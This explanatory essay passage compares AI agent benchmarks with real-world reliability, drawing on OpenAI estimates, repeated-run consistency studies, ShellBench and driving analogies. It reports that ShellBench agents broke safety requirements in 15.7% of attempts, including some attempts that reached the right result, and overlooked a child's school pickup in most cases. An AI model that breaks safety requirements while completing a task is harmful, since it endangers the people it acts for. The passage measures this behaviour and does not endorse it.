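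OpenAI's figures for its own research work show a similar difference between benchmarks and practice. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software to serve models. Even work that looked complete could contain errors that took people a long time to correct. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they describe an unusually skilled group of users. Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

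AI models can also be inconsistent when they repeat a task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times. Models often solved a task in some runs but not others, and rewording the instructions could change the result. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general assistant tasks.

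Their measure of consistency equals (2*p* − 1)² for a task that an agent solves with probability *p*. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, and one that succeeds half the time gets zero. An agent that improved from 10% to 90% on every task would score 0.64 both times. The flat trend therefore shows that agents remain unpredictable, but their failure rate may still be falling. Kapoor and Narayanan worked on this study too, so it isn't independent support for their earlier essay.

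Newer models still can't reliably repeat a success. In ShellBench, a test of personal tasks built from more than 10 million anonymised interactions, each agent tried every task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. The agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts.

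*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The drop was much steeper in software engineering than in structured data extraction, where success barely fell as tasks got longer. The three best models still passed about 80% or more of the very long tasks, so length alone doesn't limit all models to the same success rate.

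The gap in these studies resembles the one in driving, but agents are at a much earlier stage. Waymo's cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, and rare situations matter because the common ones mostly go well. An agent that fails a third of its everyday tasks hasn't reached that stage. Its common failures make any rare ones hard to detect, so these figures can't yet support the claim that rare failures will limit how reliable agents become. Fast progress at this stage doesn't rule out such a limit either, since Karpathy's flawless ride came six years before Waymo opened driverless service to the public.

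Some of the failures look alike, in that both systems often did the main job while giving too little weight to something else that mattered. ShellBench agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and about 10% of their attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement. Waymo's cars completed journeys on which they passed a stopped school bus.

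### Driving as one example among many

People use driving as the example partly because its development has been public, expensive and behind schedule. Translation would lead to a different conclusion, since language models have made it fairly easy to build a translation program, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. Coding assistants also spread quickly while still unreliable, because programmers could check the output.

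Other technologies have spread slowly for reasons unrelated to rare events. Trains run on fixed tracks and should meet fewer surprises than cars, but *Dude, where is my self-driving train?* attributes their slow automation partly to an American labour provision that lets employers cut jobs only as the workers who hold them retire or leave. The article also argues that the law may hold machines to a higher standard than human operators. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it.

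A third kind of obstacle, seen in medicine, is a mistake in how developers build and test a system. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which often wouldn't be known when a warning was needed. More data about rare patients wouldn't have corrected this mistake.

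Slow adoption therefore can't show that a long tail is the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor have the best evidence for a general pattern. They also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. But decisions about people raise questions of law and fairness that spreadsheets and travel bookings don't, so this evidence supports their prediction more for high-stakes work than for ordinary office tasks.

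A fairer test would choose a broad list of tasks in advance and record, for each, when a system first gave a convincing demonstration and when people stopped checking its work. Even for driving, the gap between these dates depends on which demonstration counts as the first. Waymo's public service opened in Phoenix 34 years after a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself in 1986, but only six years after Karpathy's flawless ride. Karpathy would also dispute using the Phoenix opening as the end date, since he counts self-driving as finished only when people no longer need a driving licence.
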